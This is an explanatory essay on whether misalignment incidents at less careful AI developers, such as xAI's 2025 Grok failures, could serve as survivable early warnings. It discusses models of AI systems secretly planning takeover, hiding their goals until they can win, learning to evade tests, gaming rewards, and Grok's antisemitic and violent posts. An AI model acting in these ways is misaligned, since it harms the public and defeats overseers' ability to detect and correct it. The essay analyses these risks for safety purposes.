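# Misalignment incidents at less careful AI developers as early warnings

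## What is a warning shot, and who is a less careful developer?

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) differ in how much they test their systems, monitor them in use and tell others when something goes wrong. Some people who study AI risk are hopeful because they expect the least careful developers to have serious misbehaviour from their systems first, while AI is still too weak to do irreparable damage, and everyone else to become more careful as a result. Sceptics doubt nearly all of this. Competitors may dismiss such failures as amateur error, the firms involved may keep quiet, or the lesson may come too late to help. Part of the disagreement arises because people on both sides use "warning shot" in different senses.

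### Misalignment and incidents

Misalignment is an AI system's tendency to act against what its developers or users intend. The standard example is a toy one, described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game, using reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and adjusts towards whatever earns it reward. The reward was the game's score, which the developers assumed would stand in for winning the race. But the score comes from hitting targets along the route and does not directly depend on progress round the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way round the track, yet its average score was 20 percent higher than that of human players.

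The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by over 100 experts, calls this sort of cause goal misspecification, meaning that the goal a developer writes down is an imperfect proxy for the one they have in mind. The report separates this from goal misgeneralisation, in which a system draws the wrong lesson from its training. In one experiment, an agent learned to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Misuse, in which a person deliberately uses a system to cause harm, is a different problem.

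An incident is an event, outside planned tests, in which an AI system's misbehaviour caused harm or could have. For example, Bengio and colleagues describe an early version of a leading chatbot that occasionally produced threats. One user reported a message in which it claimed it could blackmail, hack, expose and ruin them. Bengio and colleagues mention no damage from that message, but it could plausibly have caused harm.

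The words "or could have" are contentious. *Name it to tame it*, an explainer from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), counts an event as an incident only if harm actually follows, and calls a potentially harmful event a "hazard". Older safety regimes also count events that cause no harm. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) notes that American nuclear operators must report an event that could have disabled the backup system for removing residual heat, even if nothing failed and nobody needed the backup. The US rules for biological research count any escape of an organism from containment, such as a spill, whether or not anyone came close to falling ill. The wider usage suits a discussion of early warnings better, because a near miss gives warning without causing harm.

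The term "incident" can be stretched too far, though. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, lists the boat race as "post-deployment", although OpenAI was running the game as an internal benchmark. The boat race is an example of misalignment, but it isn't an incident, because a boat burning in a video game could not have harmed anyone.

### Two meanings of "warning shot"

In March 2020 Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, asked readers of the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers, *What are the most plausible "AI Safety warning shot" scenarios* (Kokotajlo, 2020). He defined a warning shot as an event that makes a substantial fraction of the people who matter in governments and AI research substantially more worried about existential risk from AI (roughly, the risk that AI destroys humanity or its prospects). His example was a system about as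 smart as a very smart politician that escapes and tries to take over the world, but gets only as far as North Korea before somebody stops it. In an edit to the question, he specified that "substantial" means more than half of those who are sceptical or dismissive at the time change their minds.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, answered that this is a high bar. He wrote that COVID-19 would probably not meet it as a warning about existential risk from pandemics, and that by this standard there may never again be a warning shot for any existential risk. By a more ordinary standard, he expected plenty of warning shots, such as AI employees embezzling funds, AI assistants threatening and manipulating their users, and AI soldiers deserting. The base rate of such failures would stay low, with an occasional high-profile case, and most people would come to see a serious problem without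 any system having seized a country. He left open whether the crude failures would have served as a warning if developers gradually eliminated them until only patient and treacherous ones remained. That would depend on how far people were willing to generalise from the crude ones.

The same difficulty came up in a later thread under *Homogeneity vs heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios*, a post by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger on how similar advanced AI systems will be to one another. Rohin Shah, also an AI safety researcher, counted a deceptive model caught during training as a warning shot, and he gave the boat race as a minor one that had already happened. Kokotajlo replied that he had a higher standard, which required a death or the loss of millions of dollars. He was confident that there would be plenty of evidence of danger anyway, and he used "warning shot" to mean an event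 that convinces people whom this evidence has not.

Shah instead asked whether an event could create consensus among experts, and he thought a finding made during training could do so. He still did not rate the boat race highly, because many experts doubted that current methods would ever produce AI with human-level general ability, and a misbehaving game agent has little bearing on that doubt. Kokotajlo eventually moved towards Shah's usage, while Shah wondered whether he should say "evidence" instead. Hubinger thought much of his disagreement with Shah might also be about wording, but he maintained that having studied reactor meltdowns in a laboratory is different from having Chernobyl as an example.

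So the term covers both events that change the minds of the public and politicians and events that give engineers evidence. The boat race shows that an event can do one without doing much of the other. Alex Irpan, a researcher whom Shah quoted in the thread, had been annoyed by the attention it received because its point was "blindingly obvious" to people in his field. He later granted that the video was the most compelling illustration of that point he could find. It became a standard example in presentations to non-specialists, although specialists learned almost nothing from it.

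The two audiences also need different things from an event. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, an analysis from mid-2026, deals with the public and political kind of warning shot. Its criteria include that the event be visceral and sudden, that it provoke hostility to further AI development, and that people perceive AI as the cause. It does not treat whether AI was actually responsible as critical. Engineers, however, learn from an event mostly by finding its actual cause, and a wrong attribution would lead them to the wrong fix. They may also learn a great deal from a dull log entry that would never get political attention.

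Kokotajlo's definition has another drawback. It counts an event as a warning shot only if it changes minds, so a warning that everyone ignores doesn't count, and warning shots work by definition. *Preparing for a warning shot* avoids this problem by describing one as "a non-existential public display of misalignment", without mentioning the reaction. The most useful definition of a warning shot is a survivable incident that gives people reason to act before a worse one, whether or not they do. An incident is survivable if the harm is limited enough for society to study the failure and change course. Under this definition, findings from planned tests are what Shah calls evidence, but they are not warning shots.

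### Three kinds of less careful developer

A less careful developer does little testing, monitoring, containment or disclosure relative to the capability of its systems. A company with fifty safety staff can therefore qualify if its models are powerful enough, while two people selling a spelling corrector may not. Bengio and colleagues define an AI developer as any organisation that designs, builds or adapts AI models or systems, which covers very different kinds of organisation.

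One kind of less careful developer is a large laboratory with weak safety practices that trains its own models at or near the frontier (the highest capability available) and serves them to many people. Critics put xAI in this group after its chatbot Grok misbehaved in public in 2025. A failure at such a company is hard to hide from its users, and its rivals have some reason to pay attention because they train their models in broadly similar ways. But these laboratories also have the most capable systems of any less careful developers, so their failures are the least certain to be survivable.

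A small team may train its own model or fine-tune an existing one, which means training it further on additional data. Fine-tuning often starts from an open-weight model, whose developer has published the trained parameters so that anyone can run or alter it. The team may have nobody whose job is safety, and few people outside it may ever hear if something goes wrong.

Other teams do no training and build on someone else's model, for example by connecting a commercial model to a company's email, payments or code. These teams are careless in what they allow the system to do. Bengio and colleagues name three features of a system's surroundings that affect how bad a loss of control could be: how critical the connected systems are, what channels the AI can reach, and which actions it has authority to take. The team building the product has a lot of influence over all three. When such a product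 fails, the team and the model's supplier can each blame the other, and outsiders may struggle to tell whether the fault is limited to that product or shared by every product that uses the same model.

Cheaper training would mainly increase the number of small teams that train or fine-tune models. Suppose, with invented figures, that a certain capability costs 100 million dollars to reach today and that the price halves every year. After five years it costs about 3 million, which far more organisations can afford. More efficient algorithms and better chips lower the price, and so does distillation, in which a developer trains a model to imitate the outputs of a stronger one. A team that fine-tunes an open-weight model pays only for the last stage of training. The number of large laboratories changes less, because they tend to spend such savings on larger models. Careful testing may not get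 cheaper at the same rate as training. The newcomers' models will still trail the frontier by a capability lag, the time between the leading developer reaching a capability and another developer reaching it.

### The chain from incident to caution

For a failure at any of these developers to make others more careful, four things have to happen in turn:

1. The incident occurs and is survivable (S).
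2. Someone notices it and reports it (N).
3. Others judge it relevant to themselves (R).
4. They act in time (A).

The chance that one flawed system in careless hands ends up as a useful warning is then

P(S) × P(N | S) × P(R | S, N) × P(A | S, N, R)

where the vertical bar means "given". Each probability is conditional on the steps before it, so the product is exact and does not require the steps to be independent of one another.

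The criteria in *Warning shots for AI existential risk* fit this chain fairly well. Likelihood belongs to the first step, and viscerality, suddenness and attribution belong to the second. An event is more likely to pass the third step if observers did not expect it. Timeliness, hostility to further development and having a policy ready belong to the fourth. The fit is loosest at the third step because the paper mainly considers society and its policymakers, whereas other developers also matter here.

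Judging an incident relevant is different from acting on it, because developers could believe a warning and still keep racing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows how this could happen. In its mathematical model of a race to build human-level AI, a disaster causes the leader and the follower the same loss, so the loss cancels out when a developer compares leading with following. A warning shot can therefore convince both developers that a disaster would be worse than they had thought, yet leave the pressure to deploy first about the same. The result depends on the assumption that the loss is symmetric, and liability rules could change the outcome in the model.

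Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of a survivable incident is 0.8, the chance that someone notices and reports it is 0.5, the chance that others judge it relevant is 0.3, and the chance that they then act in time is 0.3. The chance that all four happen is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.036, or less than 4 percent, even though each step has at least a 30 percent chance. Improving the least likely steps could raise this figure the most. Making a survivable incident certain would raise it only to 0.045, while doubling the chance that others judge the incident relevant would raise it to 0.072.

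More incidents would give more chances for a useful warning. If each of twenty flawed systems has a 0.036 chance of producing one, and the outcomes are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.036)^20, or about 0.52. That figure depends heavily on the assumption of independence. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* describes "frog boiling", in which people get used to each new normal and never become alarmed. Its examples come from armed robotics, where drones that dropped tear gas in 2018 and again in 2024 caused regional outrage but no lasting response. Repetition could also help, as Christiano's periodic blow-ups suggest, if a fifth failure reveals a pattern that the first could not. Some obstacles are also common to all twenty cases. For instance, if the law doesn't require anyone to report incidents, most of them may go unreported.

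| Assumption about twenty flawed systems (invented numbers) | Chance of at least one useful warning |
|---|---|
| Outcomes are independent | 0.52 |
| Each failed warning cuts the next one's chance by a tenth | 0.27 |
| Each failed warning raises the next one's chance by a tenth | 0.89 |
| Even odds that reporting works in every case or in none | 0.39 |

With habituation at that rate, even an endless series of incidents would not raise the chance much above 0.30, whereas the chance would approach certainty under independence. How people respond to repetition therefore matters at least as much as the exact value of any one step, and it is harder to estimate.

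In the first step, the 0.2 that remains after a 0.8 chance of a survivable incident includes both flaws that never surface and failures that nobody gets to learn from. If the chance of the second kind is only 0.01 per case, the chance of at least one such failure over twenty independent cases is about 0.18, and it could come before any useful warning.

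## Would careless developers fail first, and survivably?

A careless developer can give an early warning only if its systems fail before other developers' systems do, and if people can still respond afterwards. The most detailed argument that this will happen is in *The Leeroy Jenkins principle* (2024) by the pseudonymous blogger titotal, who argues that if many AI systems want to seize power, the first to try will be one that has badly misjudged its chances. The name comes from a video of an online game in which an impatient player charges at the monsters while his team is still planning, and gets them all killed.

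### The most overconfident system acts first

The argument starts from the observation that people can be very able in one area and foolish in another. Isaac Newton, for example, spent much of his time on alchemy and biblical numerology. An AI system might likewise be brilliant at mathematics but hopeless at predicting how governments would respond to an attack. It would also have little chance to practise, because its experiments could expose it.

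Such a system also cannot wait forever. A rival system with different goals may strike first, people may discover the plan, or the developer may replace the system with a new version. In an earlier post, the same blogger made a rough estimate of a system's overall chance of success by dividing its chance of defeating humanity by the number of competing systems. By this formula, a system should wait if its chance of defeating humanity grows faster than the number of competitors, and attack immediately, even with a 1 percent chance, if the number of competitors grows faster. Systems that improve slowly therefore have the most reason to attack early.

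titotal then built a toy model. A thousand systems are all secretly planning to take over, and each guesses how many years of preparation it needs for a good chance of winning (say, 80 percent). The right answer is 10 years. The guesses follow a bell curve centred on 10 with a standard deviation of 2, so about two thirds of the systems are within two years of the truth. But the date of the first attack depends only on the lowest guess. In repeated runs the first attack most often came at about 3.8 years, and it never came anywhere near year 10.

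This follows from a standard result about extremes. The largest of 1,000 random draws from a bell curve lies on average 3.24 standard deviations above the centre, and the smallest lies equally far below it. The expected earliest guess is therefore 10 − 2 × 3.24, or about 3.5 years. (The average is a little lower than the most common value because the distribution of earliest guesses is lopsided.)

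With only 10 systems, the most likely time of the first attack moved to 7.5 years, and the first attacker was still almost never ready. It would be ready only if all ten systems guessed 10 years or more, which has a chance of about one in a thousand. With three systems, that chance is one in eight. titotal thought an attack four or more years early was about as likely with three systems, but on the stated assumptions its chance is only about 7 percent. The argument therefore needs a fair number of systems. titotal thinks there will be more than three, especially if successive versions of one product count separately.

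In another simulation, developers released systems one after another over five years. As the systems improved, the preparation needed for a successful attack fell from 10 years to 1, and the standard deviation of their guesses about that time fell from 3 years to 1. Over 10,000 runs, the median first attack came after 1.7 years and was 7.6 years premature. titotal could make the attackers win by stretching the releases over 50 years, starting the required preparation at 100 years and shrinking the errors to almost nothing by the end. The early systems were then still preparing when accurate and much faster ones arrived. When the required preparation started at 70 years instead, the first attack was premature again.

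titotal says these numbers are made up, and the model leaves out caution. A system might wait until it was nearly certain of success, in which case even a premature attack could succeed. titotal replies that every system would have to be that cautious, since a single system that acted on worse odds could fail and serve as a warning.

Some evidence suggests that current systems misjudge their own abilities. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked language models to predict whether they would succeed at various tasks. Every model was overconfident. Newer and larger models were generally no better at predicting which tasks they would complete, although Anthropic's Claude models improved. On tasks with many steps, several leading models grew more overconfident as they went along. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their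 estimates, so the bad decisions came from bad estimates, which is the kind of mistake titotal's argument depends on. However, ordinary tasks are very different from taking over the world, and some models became less overconfident after failing.

### From overconfident systems to careless developers

Titotal's model does not include developers, so its result would be the same if all 1,000 systems came from one careful company. Applying it to careless developers requires the further assumption that systems which act prematurely are more likely to reach the outside world if their developers are careless.

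Careless developers may fail first because people with bad judgement may build systems with bad judgement. titotal suggests something similar about humans who plan to seize power using AI. A realistic group would spend ten years testing its system, while a gullible one would believe the hype, attack after one year and fail, perhaps with a worse system as well. A simpler reason is that a careful developer would catch a system's clumsy escape attempt in a contained test, while one that does little testing would see it only after release, if at all. The difference in testing is the stronger reason because it follows from what makes a developer careless.

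Something similar happens among developers. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, considered several people who could each take a step that affects everyone. If each relies on personal judgement, somebody will take the step more often than is best, even if they all mean well. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* gives the reason, which is that whoever most underestimates the harm is the most likely to act. That essay disputes that such actions have usually turned out badly, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede the historical record does not support their principle. But the argument about careless developers requires only that the most optimistic ones release their systems early, which could happen even if unilateral action is not harmful on the whole.

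Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who wrote a report on power-seeking AI, expects the number of developers able to build dangerous systems to grow. Even if most are careful, some may be overconfident, more tolerant of risk, or free of the laws and market pressures that restrain the others.

Which developer fails first also depends on how much work each developer's systems do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful frontier developer runs ten times as many AI agents as a careless rival, and that each of the rival's agents fails five times as often. The careful developer then has two failures for every one of the rival's, so the chance that the rival fails first is only one in three. With twenty such rivals, the chance that one of them fails first is about 91 percent. It is therefore much safer to predict that some careless developer will fail first than that a particular one will.

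### How alike are the guesses?

titotal's simulations draw every guess independently. Real systems share training data and methods, so they may also share mistakes, and successive versions of one product are likely to share the most. Let ρ be the correlation between any two systems' guesses, where 0 means the guesses are unrelated and 1 means they are identical. Each guess then has two sources of error:

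guess = 10 + 2 × (√ρ × shared error + √(1−ρ) × own error)

Both errors follow a standard bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The shared error moves all the guesses together and averages out to zero, so only the systems' own errors pull the earliest guess below the rest:

expected earliest guess = 10 − 2·√(1−ρ)·m

Here m is the expected value of the largest of n standard normal draws, about 3.24 for 1,000 systems, 1.54 for 10 and 0.85 for 3.

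| Correlation ρ | Expected earliest guess, 1,000 systems | 10 systems | 3 systems | Chance that none of 1,000 acts before year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5 years | 6.9 years | 8.3 years | practically 0 |
| 0.5 | 5.4 years | 7.8 years | 8.8 years | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 7.1 years | 8.6 years | 9.2 years | 6% |
| 0.95 | 8.6 years | 9.3 years | 9.6 years | 23% |

If the systems' guesses have a correlation of 0.8, the expected earliest guess among a thousand systems is about the same as among eight or nine independent ones. The first attack is still nearly three years premature on average, so the argument holds in a weaker form. But the typical system follows the first by 2.9 years, compared with 6.5 if the guesses were independent, which leaves less time to respond.

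Nobody knows the value of ρ. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for probabilities on 568 forecasting questions with known outcomes, and found a mean correlation of 0.77 between their errors. That figure can't be used for ρ, because Spiro defines the error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so the same outcome enters every model's error. If half the events happened, forecasters who independently picked random numbers between 0 and 1 would still show an error correlation of 0.75.

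*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time on one dataset, compared with a third if they had chosen at random. Larger and more accurate models had more closely correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend after allowing for the agreement that accuracy alone would cause. For this reason, *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cautions that counting providers or model families may overstate how diverse a group of models is. These results concern test questions, and systems' errors in estimating their chances in a conflict may not be correlated in the same way. Still, the results suggest that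 it is too generous to assume these errors are independent, especially as systems improve.

But shared errors don't necessarily delay the first attack. The formula assumes that the guesses are right on average, and Barkan and colleagues found overconfidence in every model they tested. If the average guess were 7 years instead of 10, the expected earliest guess at a correlation of 0.8 would fall from 7.1 to 4.1 years, and many other systems would act early too.

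### Would similar systems fail together?

In the post on homogeneity that started the argument over what "warning shot" means, Evan Hubinger expected advanced systems to be very alike, mostly for economic reasons. Training a system costs far more than running it, so he expected its developer to deploy many copies and most other organisations to buy or license it instead of training their own. Those that did compete would probably copy a method that had already worked, because a failed training run is expensive. Developers would also use their first advanced systems to help build the next ones, which might inherit the same flaws.

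If so, Hubinger argued, the systems in use will all be aligned or misaligned to about the same degree. If the first advanced system conceals its real goals and its developer misses this in training, its copies and closely related systems could wait and act together, leaving nobody a chance to recover. In titotal's model, similar goals would also remove much of a system's reason to act quickly, since it loses little if its replacement has the same goals.

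Hubinger expected less cautious organisations to build such systems eventually, once the cost had fallen. By then, he thought, frontier systems would be so much more advanced that those organisations' systems would be too weak by comparison to threaten humanity's existence. On this view, careless developers' failures would be survivable but would not necessarily come first, because a frontier developer would reach each dangerous capability before them.

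Rohin Shah accepted that developers would use similar algorithms but expected them to fine-tune their systems on very different data, which could affect alignment. Hubinger thought that fine-tuning a sufficiently general system would mostly direct it to a task rather than change its underlying goals. Shah also doubted that similarity would make cooperation easy, because humans are very similar to each other and still fail to coordinate, and even identical systems can conflict if each cares about its own situation.

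Shah listed several ways a warning could still occur. A system might be so incompetent that it did something plainly bad before anyone could sensibly call it aligned or misaligned. A misaligned system might attempt a deception and bungle it, or gamble on a poor plan because its developer was about to replace it. A person or another AI system might expose it. Shah thought similarity between AI systems reduced only the chance of exposure by another AI. Hubinger replied that a coordinated attempt is harder to bungle and that replacement by a similar system is less of a threat. He added that if a system were too clumsy to hide its deception, its developer would presumably find out during training and not deploy it.

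That last reply is much less convincing for a careless developer, which may not look for deception, or may find signs of it and release the system anyway. Clumsy deceptive systems are therefore most likely to reach the public through careless developers, even if all developers' systems are much the same. A commenter suggested that a second group might skimp on alignment work to compete. Hubinger expected the group to copy the first developer's alignment methods because that would be easiest and safest. This may be true of a large competitor, but it is harder to believe of a small team with no one working on safety.

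Shah gave rough probabilities for warnings of different sizes. He assumed that capabilities would not jump suddenly, that the alignment problem was still unsolved, and that AI systems able to cause each level of harm deliberately were already doing much of the world's work. He gave 95 percent to minor damage, 90 percent to legally punishable misconduct such as embezzlement, and 60 percent to major damage that would be huge news. He gave only 20 percent to a failed attempt to take over the world, the event in titotal's model.

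### Why stronger systems may give fewer warnings

Daniel Kokotajlo gave a reason to expect no failed takeover attempts even if capability grows smoothly. He distinguished three skills: taking over the world, deceiving people, and judging whether a takeover would succeed. If a system becomes good at deception and at judging its chances before it is able to win, it will keep quiet until it can win, and the first attempt will succeed. He compared this to a mutiny, in which the crew hide their intentions until they are strong enough to overpower the captain. In titotal's terms, systems' guesses about their chances have almost no error left by the time any system has a real chance.

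Shah agreed that this was plausible for a takeover but not for lesser deceptions. People constantly deceive one another without being able to take over the world, and he saw no reason for AI systems to be different. The overconfidence that Barkan and colleagues measured also counts against Kokotajlo's ordering, at least for now, because AI systems' ability to judge their own chances of success does not seem to be improving rapidly.

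Carlsmith expects weak systems to give some warnings if alignment is a real problem. Such systems are more likely to misbehave where people will notice, and they are easier to correct. But he expects warnings to become rarer as systems grow more capable, whether or not anyone has made them safer. A more capable system can better predict what people want to see and which attempts to gain power they would detect. Good behaviour could then give the false impression that developers had fixed the earlier problems, or that those problems had come from a lack of intelligence.

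The period in which warnings occur could also be short. Carlsmith suggests that a system may need much the same understanding to see why power is useful as to see why getting caught is bad for it. If so, systems could come to see the second soon after the first, even while AI progresses gradually.

Some fixes could make this worse by correcting the visible behaviour and leaving its cause in place. A developer that penalises a system for lying may teach it to avoid only the lies that the developer can detect. Carlsmith cites a simple precedent from simulated evolution. The computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to stop his digital organisms from replicating too fast, so his program tested each mutant in isolation and deleted the fast ones. The organisms evolved to recognise the test and stop replicating while it lasted. When Ofria randomised the test's inputs, they evolved to only sometimes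 perform the tasks that sped up their replication, so some still passed. They had no understanding of what they were doing, which suggests that concealment can arise from selection alone, well before a system can plan it.

Careless developers do little to correct crude misbehaviour, so their models may keep failing visibly after careful developers have trained such failures away. This is less likely for teams that build on another company's model, because they inherit any corrections that company has made, along with any flaws those corrections hide.

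### When is the failure survivable?

Pessimists and optimists agree that any disaster that serves as a warning would probably come from an AI system much weaker than one able to kill everyone. If Anyone Builds It's *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to a book about the dangers of superintelligence, argues that this is almost certain because a system able to kill everyone would not make clumsy mistakes that let people stop it. This leaves open whether people could learn anything about stronger systems from such a disaster.

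A weak system's failure tends to stay small because seizing power takes many steps. The system may need to obtain money and computing power, break into other computers, persuade people to help, and keep all of this hidden. If a plan needs 30 independent steps to succeed, and the system has a 90 percent chance at each, the plan has about a 4 percent chance of working. People could also notice the attempt at any step, and they may have better AI systems to help them, because a careless developer's model is usually less capable than the leading ones.

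A modest improvement in reliability could remove that protection. By the same arithmetic, if the chance of success at each step rises to 99 percent, the whole plan, which almost always failed before, would succeed 74 percent of the time.

The danger is greatest if a careless developer can reach high capability cheaply. A new training method might let a small team catch up with the frontier before others have prepared defences. A large laboratory with weak safety practices may be at the frontier already. Carlsmith notes that developers who spend less on alignment may be able to improve their systems faster, in which case the least careful developers would have the most powerful systems. He adds that responsible developers often have more money and talent, which makes this less likely.

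Surviving a failure also depends on whether anyone can switch the system off. A company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it if it notices the problem, but a developer that has published an open-weight model cannot recall the copies other people have downloaded. A system that copies itself onto outside machines without permission creates the same problem. Carlsmith notes that a laboratory can easily shut down a system it catches trying to open a Bitcoin wallet, and contrasts this with removing a system from an unknown number of computers.

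Even a weak system can do immense harm if its developer connects it to the wrong thing. titotal observes that a programmable calculator could kill billions if somebody wired it to nuclear launch systems. Some harms also spread by themselves. A bridge collapse does limited damage, as Carlsmith points out, whereas an engineered virus becomes harder to contain the longer it circulates. If a careless developer's system helped release such a virus by mistake, the damage could keep growing even if the system was weak.

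Finally, a failure that is survivable once may not be survivable in thousands of places at the same time. Suppose 10,000 businesses use copies of one model, and each copy has a one in 10,000 chance of a serious failure in a given year. If the failures are independent, about one will happen each year, and people can study each one. But if every copy has the same flaw and the same event triggers it, most years will pass without any failure, and then all 10,000 copies will fail together, with no smaller failure beforehand.

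## What has gone wrong at less careful developers?

The failures so far are much smaller than the bungled takeover in titotal's model. Most involve a chatbot posting something vile or a program cheating on a test. The best documented ones come from xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023. Its chatbot, Grok, answers people in public on X, the social network Musk also owns, so anyone can see its mistakes.

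### Grok in February and May 2025

Grok's troubles in 2025 mostly began with its system prompt, the instructions a developer gives a chatbot before any conversation starts. Rewriting these takes minutes, whereas retraining a model is slow and expensive. *MechaHitler*, a documentary from the careers advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, describes how xAI came to rely on this shortcut. In February 2025, Grok was answering that Musk and Donald Trump deserved the death penalty. xAI added an instruction to stop it, but users could still get similar answers about Trump with a little prodding.

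Later that month, users found that Grok would not name Musk when they asked who spread the most misinformation on X. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that when users asked Grok to show its reasoning, they found an instruction to ignore all sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI engineer, blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". He wrote that the employee had thought the change would help and that Musk had nothing to do with it. xAI reversed the change once users pointed it out.

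In May, Grok began answering questions about baseball, animals and taxes with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim for which there is no evidence. Users noticed this first as well. xAI said someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt, and that the change told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. According to Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*, the change happened at 3:15 a.m. California time, which led many people to suspect Musk. xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts and to stop employees from changing them without review. It was also supposed to have a team monitoring Grok around the clock from then on.

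Bad instructions are the best explanation for both cases. In February Grok did what its prompt told it to do, and disclosed the instruction when users asked. There may have been a little misalignment in May, since whoever wrote the instruction probably did not want Grok to bring it up in conversations about baseball. But the company's weak control over the prompt was more serious. In February one employee changed what Grok told the public about the company's owner, and three months later somebody could still change the prompt without approval.

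### Grok in July 2025

On 4 July, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok significantly. Around the same time, xAI added a line to the prompt telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, as long as they were well substantiated. It also removed a line telling Grok to research partisan questions deeply before answering, according to the National Law Review, which cites the Wall Street Journal.

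At about 11 p.m. in California on 7 July, an update to Grok's code accidentally restored old instructions that xAI had discarded. Users in Poland, where it was 8 a.m., soon noticed Grok posting obscene abuse about politicians. Nine hours after the update, a troll account with a Jewish-sounding surname mocked children who had died in a flood in Texas. When other users asked Grok to comment, it made antisemitic remarks about the surname. Over the day, it also praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler", wrote violent sexual fantasies about a real user and gave advice on breaking into his home. The U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025) states that Grok repeated one antisemitic trope more than 100 times in an hour.

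Grok's behaviour was also erratic. It would praise Hitler when one user baited it, then condemn him when another followed up. Users shared the worst replies most widely, which drew in more people who wanted to see what else they could make it post. 80,000 Hours suggests that Grok's access to live posts on X may have made this worse by exposing it to posts about its own behaviour.

xAI noticed the problem on the morning of 8 July and switched off Grok's text replies at 3:13 that afternoon, a little over 16 hours after the update. The monitoring team had therefore either missed the problem overnight or lacked the authority to act on it.

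The company's explanation changed over the next few days. On 8 July it said it was acting to block hate speech before Grok posted it. On 9 July Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". xAI gave its full account late on 11 July, and Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes it at length. xAI had run experiments on the restored instructions, including removing parts one at a time to see what changed. It blamed three lines, which told Grok to be unafraid of offending politically correct people, to understand a post's tone and context and reflect them in its reply, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. As a result, xAI said, Grok sometimes ignored its core values to be engaging, and it reinforced any hatred already in a conversation.

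xAI called this an isolated incident and blamed the instructions rather than the underlying model, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior*. Its experiments don't settle that question. An ablation can show that a model misbehaves only when a certain line is present, but a better-trained model might have followed the same line without praising Hitler. To separate the two causes, someone would need to give the same instructions to other companies' models and compare the results.

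The problem may have come partly from the model itself. Solomon Messing, a researcher at New York University who used to work at Twitter, told Engadget that a change in training was a more likely cause than a line in the prompt. xAI had not yet disclosed the old instructions, so he was doubting only the line about political incorrectness. But he also said he would have trained the model against hate speech and run a separate filter to catch it, and that criticism also applies to xAI's later explanation. After Grok came back, Musk wrote that he had spent several hours trying to fix the problem through the prompt and found it too hard. If the instructions had been the whole cause, removing them should have been enough.

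The July incident therefore had all three causes. Bad instructions started it, and missing safeguards let it run for 16 hours. It also involved misalignment, because xAI wanted Grok to be engaging within limits, but its instructions encouraged Grok to be engaging without stating those limits strongly enough. This resembles OpenAI's boat race, except that the flawed objective there was a game score rather than a written instruction. The National Law Review takes a similar view, attributing this and earlier chatbot scandals to poor human oversight rather than to inexplicable "rogue" behaviour.

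xAI removed the old code, restructured the system around it and published the new prompt. It did not delay its next model, Grok 4, which it launched on 9 July as planned, while Grok's replies on X were still off. Within a day or so, users found the new model searching for Musk's own opinions before it answered questions on controversial subjects.

### What the July incident cost xAI

Politicians reacted quickly. On 11 July, 20 members of the House of Representatives from both parties sent Musk a letter, which Congressman Josh Gottheimer's office published in *Gottheimer, Bipartisan Colleagues Sound the Alarm* (2025). They asked what xAI had altered before 4 July, what data it had trained Grok on, and which safeguards it had in place. One of their seven questions addressed the disputed cause of Grok's behavior. If Grok produced Nazi material once certain filters were gone, they asked, why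 shouldn't people conclude that the problem lay in the training data and the model itself? The Senate-hosted letter followed on 21 July, but neither letter could compel xAI to do anything.

Abroad, a Turkish court blocked some of Grok's posts, which had also insulted Turkey's president, and Poland asked the European Commission to investigate. The US government had taken no formal action by the end of the month. Linda Yaccarino, the chief executive of X, resigned the day after the posts. The National Law Review attributes her departure to the incident, but 80,000 Hours found no direct evidence of a connection.

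The US government also gave xAI new business. On 14 July, six days after the posts, CDAO (2025), the Pentagon's office for digital technology and AI, announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI worth up to $200 million each. The announcement did not mention the incident. A group of Jewish House Democrats objected in a letter to the defence secretary, warning of the risk from a "compromised product" (Jewish Insider, *Jewish Democrats press Pentagon about Grok contract after antisemitic meltdown*, 2025). According to 80,000 Hours, the Pentagon conceded that some of Grok's output was questionable but said the same of every AI system it used.

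Civilian agencies hesitated for a little longer. Futurism, citing Wired, reports that a deal to supply Grok to federal agencies was nearly complete when the posts appeared. Managers at the General Services Administration (GSA), which was responsible for the deal, kept asking for Grok, to the astonishment of their staff. But just before the announcement, they had staff remove it from the offering. The official reason is unclear. In September, GSA (2025) announced an agreement with xAI after all, letting each agency use Grok for 18 months for 42 cents. The only sign of a commercial penalty from the government therefore lasted about two months. Tesla, Musk's car company, went ahead and put Grok in its vehicles a week after the incident.

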